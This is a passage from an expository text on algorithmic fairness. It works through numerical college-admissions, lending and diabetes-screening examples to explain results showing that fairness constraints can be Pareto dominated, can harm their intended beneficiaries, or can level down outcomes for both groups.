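Cherry-picking is a risk with fairness measures that compare the quality of decisions between groups, using a score that rises with every kind of correct decision, such as accuracy or the success rate among accepted people. Favier and Calders prove that, for such measures, there are groups and performance measures for which every best rule cherry-picks. They constructed these cases for the proof and say they don't know how often similar ones occur in practice, but they expect them to be fairly common because data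 about marginalised groups are often worse. The theorem shows only that cherry-picking can happen, so it is a reason to check who is accepted within each group rather than to give up optimisation.

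## Why constrained policies are almost always dominated

The college in Favier and Calders' example cared only about graduates. Most admissions committees want several things, and their members disagree about how much each one matters. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that if a committee settles this disagreement by choosing a policy that meets one of several well-known fairness conditions, there is almost always another available policy that every member would prefer.

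### A committee that disagrees

Suppose the second bank's 200 applicants apply to a college instead. A strong applicant has a 90% chance of graduating if admitted and a weak one has a 50% chance. As before, group A has 60 strong applicants and 40 weak ones, and group B has 30 and 70. The college has 90 places. Everyone on the committee wants more graduates and more students from group B, which is underrepresented at the college, but they weigh these goals differently. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' model, the value of admitting someone is

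u(x) = r(x) + λ for an applicant in group B, and u(x) = r(x) for an applicant in group A,

where r(x) is the chance of graduating if admitted. The number λ is zero or more, and it gives the worth of one extra student from group B, measured in graduates. A member whose λ is below 0.4 wants to admit all 90 strong applicants, which gives 81 graduates and 30 students from group B. A member whose λ is above 0.4 prefers a weak applicant from group B to a strong one from group A, and would give all 90 places to group B and expect 57 graduates.

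These members differ widely, but they rank the applicants within each group in the same order. The earlier exchange argument therefore applies to all of them at once, because swapping a weak applicant for a stronger one from the same group doesn't change the number selected from group B. Any policy that no such swap can improve has a cut-off for each group.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove it for any family in which the evaluators agree about which applicants would be worth admitting if places were unlimited, and rank members of the same group in the same order. An efficient policy also has to fill all the places if enough applicants are worth admitting. Some pairs of cut-offs are still inefficient. For example, admitting 90 people from group A and nobody from group B produces 69 graduates, which is worse on both counts than admitting the 90 strong applicants.

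The theorem concerns policies that are strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that some other policy that fits the number of places is better for every evaluator in the family, not just better for one and no worse for the rest.

### Conditions about what would have happened

Admission can change the outcome the college is trying to predict, because an applicant it rejects may graduate from another university or not at all. Researchers therefore write Y(1) for whether an applicant would graduate if admitted and Y(0) for whether they would graduate if rejected. Only one of these can be observed for each applicant. Several fairness conditions depend on these potential outcomes, or on what would have happened if the applicant had belonged to another group.

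| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and equal rates among those who would not |
| Conditional principal fairness | Equal admission rates across groups among applicants who have the same Y(0), the same Y(1) and the same values of some chosen features |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, an equal share in each group who would have graduated if admitted |
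| Counterfactual fairness | For applicants with any given features, the same chance of admission as if they had belonged to another group |
| Path-specific fairness | The same comparison, but counting only some of the ways in which group membership affects the decision |

Path-specific fairness requires a causal diagram. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' version, race affects an applicant's educational opportunities, which affect both college preparation and the admissions test score. Preparation also affects the score. A committee might accept that better-prepared applicants get in more often, but object to the part of the score that comes from test coaching. It would then ask how the score would change if race altered opportunities but not preparation. The committee may still consider race directly, as in an affirmative action policy.

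It is not obvious what changing someone's race would mean. Some researchers avoid the problem by studying changes in perceived race, for example by changing the name on a job application.

### Two cut-offs and three equations

Suppose the committee adopts counterfactual equalised odds. In group A, 74 applicants would graduate if admitted and 26 would not, while in group B the numbers are 62 and 38. An undominated policy has one cut-off per group, so the committee has two numbers to choose. It has to fill 90 places and admit would-be graduates at the same rate in both groups, and these two requirements settle both numbers. The college admits 45.5 strong applicants from group A on average, all 30 strong ones from group B, and 14.5 weak ones from group B. (The fractions come from lotteries among equally promising people.)

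This policy admits 55% of the would-be graduates in each group. But it admits 17% of the would-be dropouts in group A and 27% of those in group B, and the committee has nothing left to adjust.

The college has to abandon cut-offs to equalise both rates. Under the policy that meets this condition and produces the most graduates, the college rejects 18 strong applicants in group A while admitting five weak ones.

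| Policy | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most graduates | 60 strong | 30 strong | 81 |
| Counterfactual equalised odds | 42 strong, 5 weak | 30 strong, 13 weak | 74 |
| 45 places for each group | 45 strong | 30 strong, 15 weak | 75 |

The policy in the last row satisfies demographic parity. It also has one more graduate and two more students from group B than the policy in the row above, so every committee member prefers it, whatever their λ.

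The three equations can all hold at once by coincidence. If the college had about 75 places, it could admit 39.5 strong applicants from group A, and 30 strong and 5.5 weak applicants from group B. This policy would be efficient and meet the whole condition. But if one weak applicant in group B became strong, the college would need about 77 places for an efficient policy to meet the condition.

The theorem generalises this. For almost every distribution of applicants' features and potential outcomes, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalised odds or conditional principal fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. The same holds for path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, for almost every distribution of actual and counterfactual features. The theorem assumes that applicants' values u(x) are spread smoothly, with no clumps at a single value, and that each group can contain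 people worth admitting. For conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness, the features that define comparable applicants must also take a finite number of values.

### What "almost every" means

Suppose applicants come in only three kinds, where a kind is a combination of features and outcome. A distribution is then three shares that add up to one, and the set of all possible distributions forms a triangle. A property holds for almost every distribution if the exceptions have zero area, as when they all lie on a line or a curve inside the triangle. A distribution drawn at random from any smooth probability density over the triangle then has zero probability of being an exception. With m kinds of applicant, the triangle becomes a simplex, a shape with m − 1 dimensions, and volume replaces area.

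If test scores can take any value, the space of distributions has infinitely many dimensions, and ordinary volume isn't defined there. No measure of size can give every open region a positive size, give small enough regions a finite size, and stay the same when a region is shifted. Mathematicians use the theory of prevalence instead. They look for a few directions in which to alter a distribution. The exceptions are negligible if, from every starting distribution, the alterations in those directions that produce an exception form a set of zero length, area or volume.

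"Almost every" refers to a space of mathematical possibilities, and real groups need not be a random draw from it. If two groups had identical distributions, a common cut-off would satisfy counterfactual equalised odds with no loss. That case is negligible under the theorem, but the theorem also applies to nearly identical groups, for which the loss could be tiny.

### The proof

The proof for counterfactual equalised odds first shows that at most one policy could satisfy the condition without being dominated. To avoid being dominated, a policy must use a cut-off for each group and fill the available places. If the condition has to hold among would-be graduates, one group's cut-off determines all the others, and at most one such set of cut-offs fills the available places.

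Nilforoshan and colleagues then alter the pool of applicants slightly, and only among those who would not graduate. They choose the alteration so that the same policy remains the only candidate, but some would-be dropouts in one group move from one side of its cut-off to the other. Let β be the size of the alteration. The candidate policy now admits would-be dropouts in that group at the rate

(η + βγ) / π,

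where π is the share of all applicants who are would-be dropouts in that group, η is the share who are also admitted before the alteration, and γ is how fast that second share changes with β. For the condition to hold, this rate has to equal the corresponding rate p* in another group. Since γ is not zero, only β = (p*π − η)/γ will do. Along this line of altered distributions, at most one point is an exception.

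The last step combines the results for individual lines. If a region of a plane meets every line parallel to a given direction in a set of zero length, the region has zero area. Prevalence extends this reasoning to infinitely many dimensions, so the exceptions are negligible in the whole space. The mechanism resembles infra-marginality because the condition depends on how many people are on each side of a cut-off, and slight changes in the population alter those numbers without changing anyone's prospects.

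The argument depends on each condition imposing more equations than there are groups, not on the conditions being causal. Nilforoshan and colleagues derive the same result for ordinary equalised odds, which uses outcomes recorded under some existing policy instead of potential outcomes. The ordinary and counterfactual versions are the same when a decision has no effect on the outcome, as when a clinic tests people for a disease they already have or don't have.

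### Why one condition forces a lottery

Counterfactual fairness can be much more restrictive than the others. Suppose the college sees only each applicant's group and whether the test score was high or low. A high scorer in group A would have had a 70% chance of a high score as a member of group B and a 30% chance of a low one. Counterfactual fairness then requires

chance for a high scorer in A = 0.7 × chance for a high scorer in B + 0.3 × chance for a low scorer in B.

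Suppose the high scorer in group A has the best chance of admission, at 80%. The right-hand side is an average of two numbers, neither above 80%, so it can equal 80% only if both do. Everyone in group B therefore has an 80% chance. A low scorer in group A might also have had either score in group B, with different probabilities, but both scores carry an 80% chance, so the average is still 80%. Everyone therefore has the same chance of admission, and the college can only hold a lottery.

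Path-specific fairness leads to the same result if it compares applicants who share all their observed features, and if an applicant with any score might have had any other score as a member of the other group. At the college with 90 places, a lottery would give every applicant a 45% chance of admission. The college would expect to admit 45 students from group B and to have 61 graduates overall, when it could have 75 graduates with the same number of students from group B.

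The argument fails in some cases. If every applicant would score exactly five points higher as a member of group A than as a member of group B, the college could use cut-offs and set the one for group A five points higher. Nilforoshan and colleagues think effects that uniform are rare, which seems right for test scores. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could base admissions on age, but still not on scores. Some versions of path-specific fairness compare averages over broader sets of applicants and don't force a lottery, though the dominance theorem usually still applies to them.

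### Simulated applicants

Nilforoshan and colleagues tested the conditions on 100,000 simulated applicants to a college with room for half of them. The target group, a third of the applicants, had fewer educational opportunities on average, and therefore weaker preparation and lower scores. Graduation depended on preparation and on whether the college admitted the applicant. The committee's λ was ¼, so it would give up one graduate to admit four more students from the target group.

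The researchers used linear programming to find this committee's preferred policy under each of the five causal conditions. All five were strongly dominated, since in each case the college could have had both more graduates and more students from the target group. Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness required a lottery, as the theory predicts.

These policies were the best for a single value of λ, so a committee with a different λ might have done better. Corbett-Davies and colleagues later simulated a million applicants, with places for a quarter of them. They mapped all the policies that each condition allows and found that none reached the frontier. Both simulations rely on invented equations, so they illustrate the theorem but can't show how much a real college would lose.

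Counterfactual predictive parity was also dominated in the simulations, although the general theorem doesn't cover it. It is the least restrictive of the five conditions, and in the small college example the college can satisfy it without any loss. If the college admits all 90 strong applicants, everyone it rejects has a 50% chance of graduating, regardless of group.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that the constrained policy is always dominated in a more realistic case, where chances of graduating follow a beta distribution (a standard bell-like curve) in each group and the target group has the lower average. Under a common cut-off, rejected applicants from the target group would have a lower average chance of graduating than other rejected applicants. To raise that average, the college has to reject some stronger applicants from the target group, which means holding the group to a higher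 standard. Moving back towards a common cut-off would increase both the number of graduates and the number of students admitted from the target group.

### When both groups lose approvals

The college has a fixed number of places, so its two groups can't both lose places. A lender or employer with no quota can approve fewer people in both groups, and Hu and Chen showed that tightening a fairness constraint can cause this.

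Hu and Chen studied a soft-margin support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between likely successes and likely failures. Training favours a wide margin on each side of the boundary and penalises past cases that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. They added Zafar and colleagues' limit on the covariance between group membership and score, and gradually reduced its tolerance from 1 to 0. They defined a group's welfare as the share of its members whom the model approves. By tracking who crosses the boundary as the tolerance falls, they can calculate both groups' welfare at every tolerance with about as much computing as training the model once.

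For any model with a positive tolerance, their method identifies which amounts of tightening produce a Pareto-dominated result. They also prove that tightening can leave both groups worse off, and demonstrate their findings on a standard census dataset. The developer doesn't gain either, because a stricter constraint can never improve the model's fit to its training data.

This can happen because the constraint compares average scores, while welfare depends on who clears the cut-off. Suppose group A has two people, with scores of 5 and 1, group B has two people, with scores of 1 and −1, and the model approves anyone above zero. The group averages are 3 and 0. If retraining changes the scores to 2 and −1 in group A and to −0.2 and −0.8 in group B, the gap between the averages shrinks from 3 to 1. But approvals fall from two to one in group A and from one to none in group B.

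Some of the damage may therefore come from using covariance as a stand-in for parity, though Hu and Chen say their methods and results extend to other convex training problems with fairness constraints. They also assume that approval always benefits the person approved, but acknowledge that a mistaken approval may not.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem depends on evaluators agreeing on how to rank people within each group. In the college example, the policy that met counterfactual equalised odds admitted five weak applicants from group A ahead of strong ones. A committee member who thought that weaker applicants gain more from college might approve of that, and so object to the alternative that everyone else prefers. If evaluators disagree enough in this way, few policies are dominated. The family also excludes evaluators who value equal rates for their own sake, because u(x)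 does not depend on the rates.

The assumption of smooth values matters too. Nilforoshan and colleagues construct a case in which half of the applicants are tied at the same value, and the college can choose among them in a way that is efficient and satisfies counterfactual equalised odds. This solution still works after small changes in the population, but only because the applicants' features predict their outcomes even among people whom the evaluators value equally. In the college example, by contrast, tied applicants from the same group are equally likely to graduate, so choosing among them doesn't help.

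Dominance also does not measure the size of the loss, so the theorem does not distinguish counterfactual equalised odds from the lottery. Compared with giving each group 45 places, counterfactual equalised odds leaves the small college with about one fewer graduate and two fewer students from group B, while the lottery leaves it with 14 fewer graduates.

Relaxing the constraint slightly can remove the problem. If the committee allows gaps of just over five percentage points, it can admit 48 strong applicants from group A, and 30 strong and 12 weak ones from group B. This policy is efficient. The admission rates for groups A and B are then 58% and 53% among would-be graduates, and 18% and 24% among would-be dropouts. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate constraints. That is true when the tolerance is small compared with the differences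 between the groups, but the theorem covers only exact equality.

The better alternatives also have to be legal. An efficient policy usually has to use each applicant's group, and US colleges may no longer explicitly consider race. If the small college could see only whether an applicant was strong or weak, a lottery would be the only way to fill its places while meeting counterfactual equalised odds. The lottery would still produce few graduates, but it would no longer be dominated, because any group-blind policy that produced more graduates would admit fewer people from group B.

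Fairness conditions that consist of a single equation are easier to defend. With two groups, demographic parity and the number of places together determine the two cut-offs, and the resulting policy can be efficient, as it is when each group gets 45 places. Corbett-Davies and colleagues object to the idea that fairness conditions are useful for arbitrating between people with different goals. Their objection holds for counterfactual equalised odds, which leads to a policy that all sides reject, but not for demographic parity in this example, which leads to a compromise between members who want 30 students from group B and members who want 90.

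If the evaluators all have the same goal, they have no disagreement to settle. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that in this case, when the number of positive decisions is unlimited, even requiring demographic parity or equal false positive rates rules out the best policy for almost every pair of risk distributions.

A defender of the constraint can also object that the theorem shows only that a better policy exists, not that the college would choose it. Without the constraint, a college that cared only about graduates would admit 30 people from group B. Under counterfactual equalised odds, it would admit 43. The constraint therefore leaves group B better off, even though the constrained policy is dominated by one the college would not have adopted.

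Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead put the preference for diversity into the college's objective, though they concede that people's preferences and the effects of decisions are hard to estimate. This is even harder for an outside regulator, which can't observe a college's λ. That is a reason for a regulator to use a constraint, but it favours demographic parity over counterfactual equalised odds, because a regulator can check parity by counting admissions, while checking equalised odds requires knowing how rejected applicants would have done.

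## When equal rates bring decisions that harm their recipients

For many decisions, a yes harms the recipient below some probability of success and helps them above it. A patient with a very low risk of a disease is better off without a test, and a borrower who will probably default is better off without a loan. If the ordinary cut-off is at the point where a yes starts to help, a constraint that raises or lowers it for one group makes some people in that group worse off. At the second bank, for example, demographic parity cut group B's gain from 21 to 6 by giving loans to people who would, on average, be worse off with them.

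### Screening for diabetes

About one American in ten has type 2 diabetes. Patients who know they have it can limit the damage by changing their diet and exercise, but a test costs money and may mean time off work. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues took their screening cut-off from earlier medical research, which suggested that patients typically benefit from a test if their risk is above 1.5%. This cut-off implies that catching a case early is worth about 67 times the cost of a test.

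The researchers estimated risk from age, body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) and race or ethnicity. They used data that a US government health survey collected from about 18,000 adults between 2011 and 2018. The survey tested everyone's blood, so the records include cases that no doctor had diagnosed.

They then removed race and ethnicity from the model, which many people would consider the obvious way to make it fair. The new model underestimates risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for White patients. It estimates a 1.15% risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, which is too low for a test, although nearly 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. It estimates a 1.9% risk for a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5, which is high enough for a test, although only 1.3% of such patients have the disease.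 Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients go without a test that they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients get one whose drawbacks are likely to outweigh its benefits.

The model that includes race recommends tests for 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. If the race-blind model's mistakes are all in the directions just described, it recommends tests for about 79% of Asian patients and 85% of White patients, so the group at greater risk is tested less often. Similarly, criminal justice tools that ignore gender tend to overestimate women's risk of reoffending and can keep low-risk women in jail.

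Suppose instead that a clinic keeps race in the model but has to screen every group at the same rate. Using a risk cut-off of 1.5% for every group means testing about 85% of patients, so the researchers considered screening the 85% of each group at highest risk.

| Group | Screened with a common cut-off | Change if every group is screened at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 93% | −8 points |
| Hispanic | 90% | −5 points |
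| Black | 88% | −3 points |
| White | 76% | +9 points |

The cut-off falls to about 1% for White patients and rises to about 2.5% for Asian patients. All three minority groups lose tests that would have benefited them, and White patients get tests they would be better off without. Refusing a test to one patient does not free up one that another patient needs, because the country can afford to test every adult.

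Requiring the clinic to miss the same share of actual cases in every group has much the same effect. With a common cut-off, 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes go without a test, compared with less than 0.1% of Asian patients who have it, because more White patients have low estimated risks. Cut-offs of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients bring both figures to 0.7%. The clinic now finds more cases among White patients, but the extra cases take too many tests to find. Among people with a 1.2% risk, finding one case takes about 83 tests, and a case is worth only 67 tests. The clinic also turns away Asian patients with a 2.4% risk, among whom 42 tests would find one case.

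Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think equal error rates are hard to justify here by their consequences, but they take the case for leaving race out of risk scores more seriously. Some people think it is inherently wrong to treat patients differently because of a group they did not choose. Others worry that race-based scores encourage the belief that races differ by nature, which could harm minority patients, many of whom already distrust the health system. American law also makes the explicit use of race hard to defend.

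The medical loss is small enough that these arguments could hold. The 30-year-old Asian patient with a 2% risk can expect to gain only about a third of the cost of a test from being screened. A small improvement in trust could outweigh that gain, but someone would have to show that leaving race out improves trust.

### Credit scores after a loan

The effect of a loan on a borrower takes longer to appear. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled it through the borrower's later credit score, which rises after repayment and falls after a default. In their simulation the rise is 75 points and the fall is 150, so for someone with a chance p of repaying, the average change is

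75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

A loan raises an applicant's score on average when p, the probability of repayment, is above two-thirds, because a default lowers the score by twice as much as a repayment raises it. A refusal leaves the score unchanged. The same ratio holds at the second bank, where a loan would raise a strong applicant's score by 52.5 points on average and lower a weak applicant's by 37.5.

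Liu and colleagues plot a group's average change in score against its approval rate and call the result an outcome curve. For group B at the second bank, it passes through these points:

| Approval rate in group B | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 30% | +15.75 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 72% | 0 |
| 100% | −10.5 |

Because the bank approves the most promising applicants first, each further approval adds no more than the one before, and the curve eventually turns down. Liu and colleagues call it active harm when the group's average score falls, and relative harm when the group does worse than it would have without a constraint. At the second bank, demographic parity leads to a 60% approval rate, which causes relative harm. Active harm begins when the rate exceeds 72%.

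Without a constraint, a bank in this model never causes active harm. The model assumes that a default is at least as bad for the bank as for the borrower, relative to what each gains from repayment, so any loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's score on average. This assumption is usually reasonable, since a bank earns only interest on a good loan but can lose the whole sum on a bad one. It would be false for a lender that profits from loans its customers can't afford.

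Both demographic parity and equal opportunity can push lending to a group past the peak and into the range where the group's average score falls. Suppose 90 of the 100 applicants in group A were strong, instead of 60. Under demographic parity, the second bank would lend to 90 people in each group, and group B's average score would fall by almost 7 points. Under equal opportunity, the bank would lend to 94% of future repayers in group A. Matching that rate in group B would take 93 loans and lower the average score there by almost 8 points. The bank would make these extra loans in group B because refusing strong applicants in group A would cost it more.

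However, equal opportunity is often the safer condition. Liu and colleagues consider two groups whose score distributions are identical except that one is shifted down by a fixed amount. If lending to everyone in the lower-scoring group who is above that group's average would raise the group's scores, then in some cases demographic parity lowers those scores while equal opportunity raises them.

A disadvantaged group is at greater risk when it is small, because bad loans to its members cost the bank little in total, so it makes them in order to keep lending to the majority. If group B had 300 applicants and group A had 100, in the original proportions, each extra percentage point of approvals would earn the bank 0.7 in group A and lose it 1.5 in group B. The bank would then meet demographic parity by cutting approvals in group A to 30%, and group B would be unaffected.

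The simulation used a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and compared Black borrowers (18% of the population) with white borrowers (82%). If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, demographic parity lowers the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity leaves them about as well off as they would be with no constraint. If a default costs ten times as much, none of the rules lowers their average score. The bank then requires a 91% chance of repayment, so it turns away many people who would gain from a loan, and a constraint can lead it to lend to some of them.

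The repayment records are real, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and a credit score is only part of a borrower's welfare. The results also change if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. If at least 30 of the 70 supposedly weak applicants in group B were strong, the 30 extra loans under demographic parity would raise the group's gain, even though the bank picks the borrowers at random.

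### When every loan helps

Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019) make the opposite assumption about borrowers in *Protecting the Protected Group*. They argue that no rational person would apply for a loan they expected to make them worse off, so every loan can be expected to benefit the borrower. Under this assumption, demographic parity can't hurt the group with fewer approvals, but equal opportunity can.

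The example has 84 applicants in each group and uses the second bank's cut-off of two-thirds. In the first group, 56 people have a 75% chance of repaying and 28 have a 25% chance. In the second group, 28 are certain to repay and 56 are certain to default. The bank lends to 56 people in the first group and 28 in the second, so the second group is worse off if everybody values a loan equally.

But these loans go to only 42 of the 49 people in the first group who would repay (86%), and to all 28 in the second. Under equal opportunity, the second group therefore counts as the favoured one. The bank's cheapest way to comply is to refuse four people in the second group who are certain to repay, cutting that group's loans from 28 to 24. The regulator has misjudged what borrowers want by counting only the loans they repay, when they also value the loans they don't. Liu and colleagues also found that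 equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group when its members' chances of repaying are very unequal.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a regulator can avoid this without knowing people's preferences exactly, as long as its measure of welfare and the true one agree on which group is worse off before the constraint. The bank's profit from each group is a concave function of the group's welfare as the regulator measures it, and peaks at the level the bank would choose without the constraint. The most profitable common level lies between the two peaks, so the constraint raises the worse-off group's measured welfare. Since the bank's rule is a cut-off, everyone in that group who would have had a loan still gets one, and some others do too. If loans never hurt on average, the group gains by any measure of welfare.

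Suppose the regulator's figures for the value of a loan are wrong by a factor of at most 1.5 in either direction. The two measures are then sure to agree if one group's welfare is more than 2.25 times the other's by those figures.

The paper says that allowing for loans with a negative expected value would not alter its statements, but the second bank is a counterexample to this one. Group B is worse off than group A in both approvals and actual gains, so the measures agree, yet demographic parity reduces group B's gain further. The guarantee depends on borrowers judging their own chances well enough to avoid harmful loans.

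### Weaker reasons to train

People may also respond to a rule before anyone makes a decision about them. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) studied employers who must promote workers from two groups at the same rate. Workers decide whether to train for a better job, and employers see only the result of an imperfect test of whether they trained.

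Suppose the better job is worth $10,000 to any worker, and training costs $5,000 for 90% of each group and $9,000 for the rest. Every trained worker passes the test, and so do 20% of untrained ones. If employers promote everyone who passes, training raises a worker's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%. That increase is worth $8,000, so only the 90% who can train for $5,000 do so.

If two groups start out identical but employers believe that nobody in group B has trained, they treat a pass by anyone in that group as luck and promote none of its members. Training is then worthless to those members, so none of them train, and the belief turns out to be correct.

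Now the government requires equal promotion rates. Employers promote 92% of group A, made up of the 90% who trained and a fifth of the others. If they still believe that nobody in group B has trained, they have to promote 92% of that group as well, including nine-tenths of those who fail the test. Training now adds only 8 percentage points to a worker's chance of promotion, worth $800. Nobody in group B trains, and the employers' belief survives. (This requires group B to be fairly small, perhaps a quarter of the workforce. Otherwise employers might prefer to promote fewer people from both groups.)

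Coate and Loury call such an outcome patronising. The benefit of training is the value of the job multiplied by how much training raises the chance of getting it. That increase is zero if employers promote everybody or nobody, and largest at some standard in between. Lowering a very high standard therefore gives workers more reason to train, while lowering a moderate one gives them less.

The example can also end better. If employers come to trust the test for both groups, 90% of each group train and the government can drop the requirement. Coate and Loury prove that stereotypes must disappear if raising the standard always reduces the share of workers promoted, even when it encourages more of them to train. As a rough guide, they expect this condition to hold when the test reveals little about whether a worker has trained, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even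 with the strongest incentives. But equal beliefs are not always an improvement, because employers may simply come to think less of the group they used to favour.

Unlike borrowers who receive bad loans, workers who get the better job without training are better off in this model, since everybody prefers that job. But they don't acquire the skill, and they would lose the job if the policy ended.

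Laboratory evidence is more encouraging about what happens while a policy lasts. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) reports experiments in which subsidies for hiring workers from the group facing discrimination practically eliminated that discrimination. But subsidies don't force employers to meet a fixed rate, so the experiments don't directly test the rule that Coate and Loury analysed.

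### Costs that shrink after the decision

Changes in the population can also work in a constraint's favour. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, imagine a lender that uses past data to choose the policy that minimises

(1 − λ) × the lender's loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ is now a fairness weight between 0 and 1. On the past data, a higher weight brings less unfairness at a greater cost to the lender. The lender then applies the policy, borrowers' scores rise or fall, and the same people apply again under the same policy. The researchers ask whether a fairer policy can now dominate a less fair one, when they judge each policy on the population it has produced.

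In their main theorem, unfairness is the rejection rate of the worse-off group, following Rawls. The theorem applies if accepting people in that group who are exactly at the lender's break-even point leaves them, on average, in a state that is cheaper for the lender than rejecting them would. There is then a positive weight on fairness below which every policy is dominated by a fairer one.

In the main simulation, the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even on average when the borrower has an 83% chance of repaying. Suppose that repaying raises such a borrower's chance of repaying the next loan to 90%. The next loan then earns 0.4 on average. If the borrower defaults, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. The first loan therefore brings an expected later profit of about 0.33, whereas a refusal brings none, so it is worth taking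 a small expected loss to lend to someone slightly below the break-even point.

The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants using the same source of credit data as Liu and colleagues. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50.

| Rise in score after repayment | Dominated fairness weights | Cut-off score for Black applicants at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|
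| 37.5 points | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 points | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 points | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants was the same throughout the dominated range.

When the researchers instead measured unfairness by the gap between the groups' rejection rates, the lender also raised the cut-off for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. White applicants were 88% of the population, so the profits lost on them outweighed the gains from lending to more Black applicants, and the lender's later loss was lowest with no weight on fairness.

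These comparisons count the lender's loss only after the population has changed, so they omit any loss on the first round of loans. The omission matters little for people just below the break-even point, but more when the cut-off drops by 75 or 100 points. The fairness measure also treats every approval as a benefit, so it can't detect the harm that Liu and colleagues describe. A borrower's score rises on average only if the chance of repaying is above 67% when repayment adds 75 points, or above 80% when it adds 37.5. The lender's own cut-off is 83%, so in the second case it would refuse few people who would gain from a loan.

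Valdrighi and colleagues warn about lenders that measure their loss by accuracy. They simulated an extreme case in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the fairness weight increased, Black applicants became less likely to repay on average, yet the lender's accuracy improved. This happened because an applicant whose chance of repaying drops from 50% to 20% after a default is easier to classify correctly, since the lender can refuse the loan and usually be right. The apparent improvement disappeared when the researchers measured the lender's loss by its profits and losses on approved loans.

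*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* extends the argument to many rounds of decisions and defines fairness as a small gap between the groups' average scores after the decisions. In a single round, this constraint can cause a near-total loss even if the groups start out almost identical. Over a longer period, simple policies that invest in people's scores can remove the gap with little loss. These policies rely on "investment candidates", who gain from a loan although the lender at first loses money on it. If repayment raises a score by 75 points and the lender breaks even at an 83% chance of repayment, these are the people whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 83%.

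## When equality is reached by making groups worse off

The earlier examples harmed people by giving them bad loans or needless tests, but a constraint can also harm people by taking away something useful. A parity condition can be met by raising the lower of two rates or cutting the higher one, and the option that worsens the objective less may leave nobody better off, which is called levelling down. The second bank levelled down under equal opportunity when it cut loans to group A and group B gained nothing, and in other cases both groups lose.

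If even the best rule that meets a constraint causes such a loss, the loss is due to the constraint. Otherwise, it is due to the implementation, because a better rule could meet the same constraint without the loss.

### Rules that use group membership

The best group-aware rule for demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal false positive rates moves the two groups' cut-offs in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues show that the lower rate therefore never falls and the higher rate never rises, and that tightening the constraint strengthens this effect. Levelling down can still happen, but only to the group that started with the higher rate.

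A group is "ahead" here if it has the higher value of the rate that the condition equalises, even if it is worse off in other ways. In the example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, the group with fewer loans had the higher true positive rate, so imposing equal opportunity reduced its loans further.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the people accepted from the group with the lower rate become less likely to succeed on average, or at best stay the same. Those accepted from the other group become more likely to succeed on average, or at worst stay the same. At the second bank, 90% of borrowers in each group repay without a constraint. Under demographic parity, half of group B's borrowers are weak applicants, and the group's repayment rate drops to 70%. Yang and colleagues warn that figures like these can make a disadvantaged group look riskier.

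### Rules that ignore group membership

A group-blind rule can narrow a gap only by raising the cut-off for everyone who looks like a member of group A and lowering it for everyone who looks like a member of group B. But the higher cut-off also applies to some members of group B, because they look like members of group A. Yang and colleagues call people who resemble the other group "masked" candidates.

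Suppose a third lender has the same stakes as the second bank, so that a loan to someone with chance p of repaying gains the lender and the borrower 3p − 2 each. It may not use group membership, and its applicants come in three kinds:

| Kind | Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Average gain per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 40 | 40 | +0.7 |
| Middling | 70% | 40 | 20 | +0.1 |
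| Weak | 30% | 20 | 40 | −1.1 |

Without a constraint, the lender accepts the strong and middling applicants, making 80 loans in group A and 60 in group B. Demographic parity requires it to close this gap of 20 percentage points. It could do so by lending to all 60 weak applicants, at a cost of 66, or by refusing all 60 middling applicants, at a cost of only 6. The lender therefore refuses the middling applicants.

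| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Gain of A | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80 | 60 | 32 | 30 |
| Demographic parity, group-blind | 40 | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| Demographic parity, group-aware | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Both groups lose loans that would have helped them. The 20 middling applicants in group B lose theirs because most people with files like theirs are in group A. If the lender could use group membership, it would refuse only 20 middling applicants in group A, and group B would lose nothing. The damage to group B therefore comes from requiring parity while banning the use of group membership, and a better algorithm could not prevent it.

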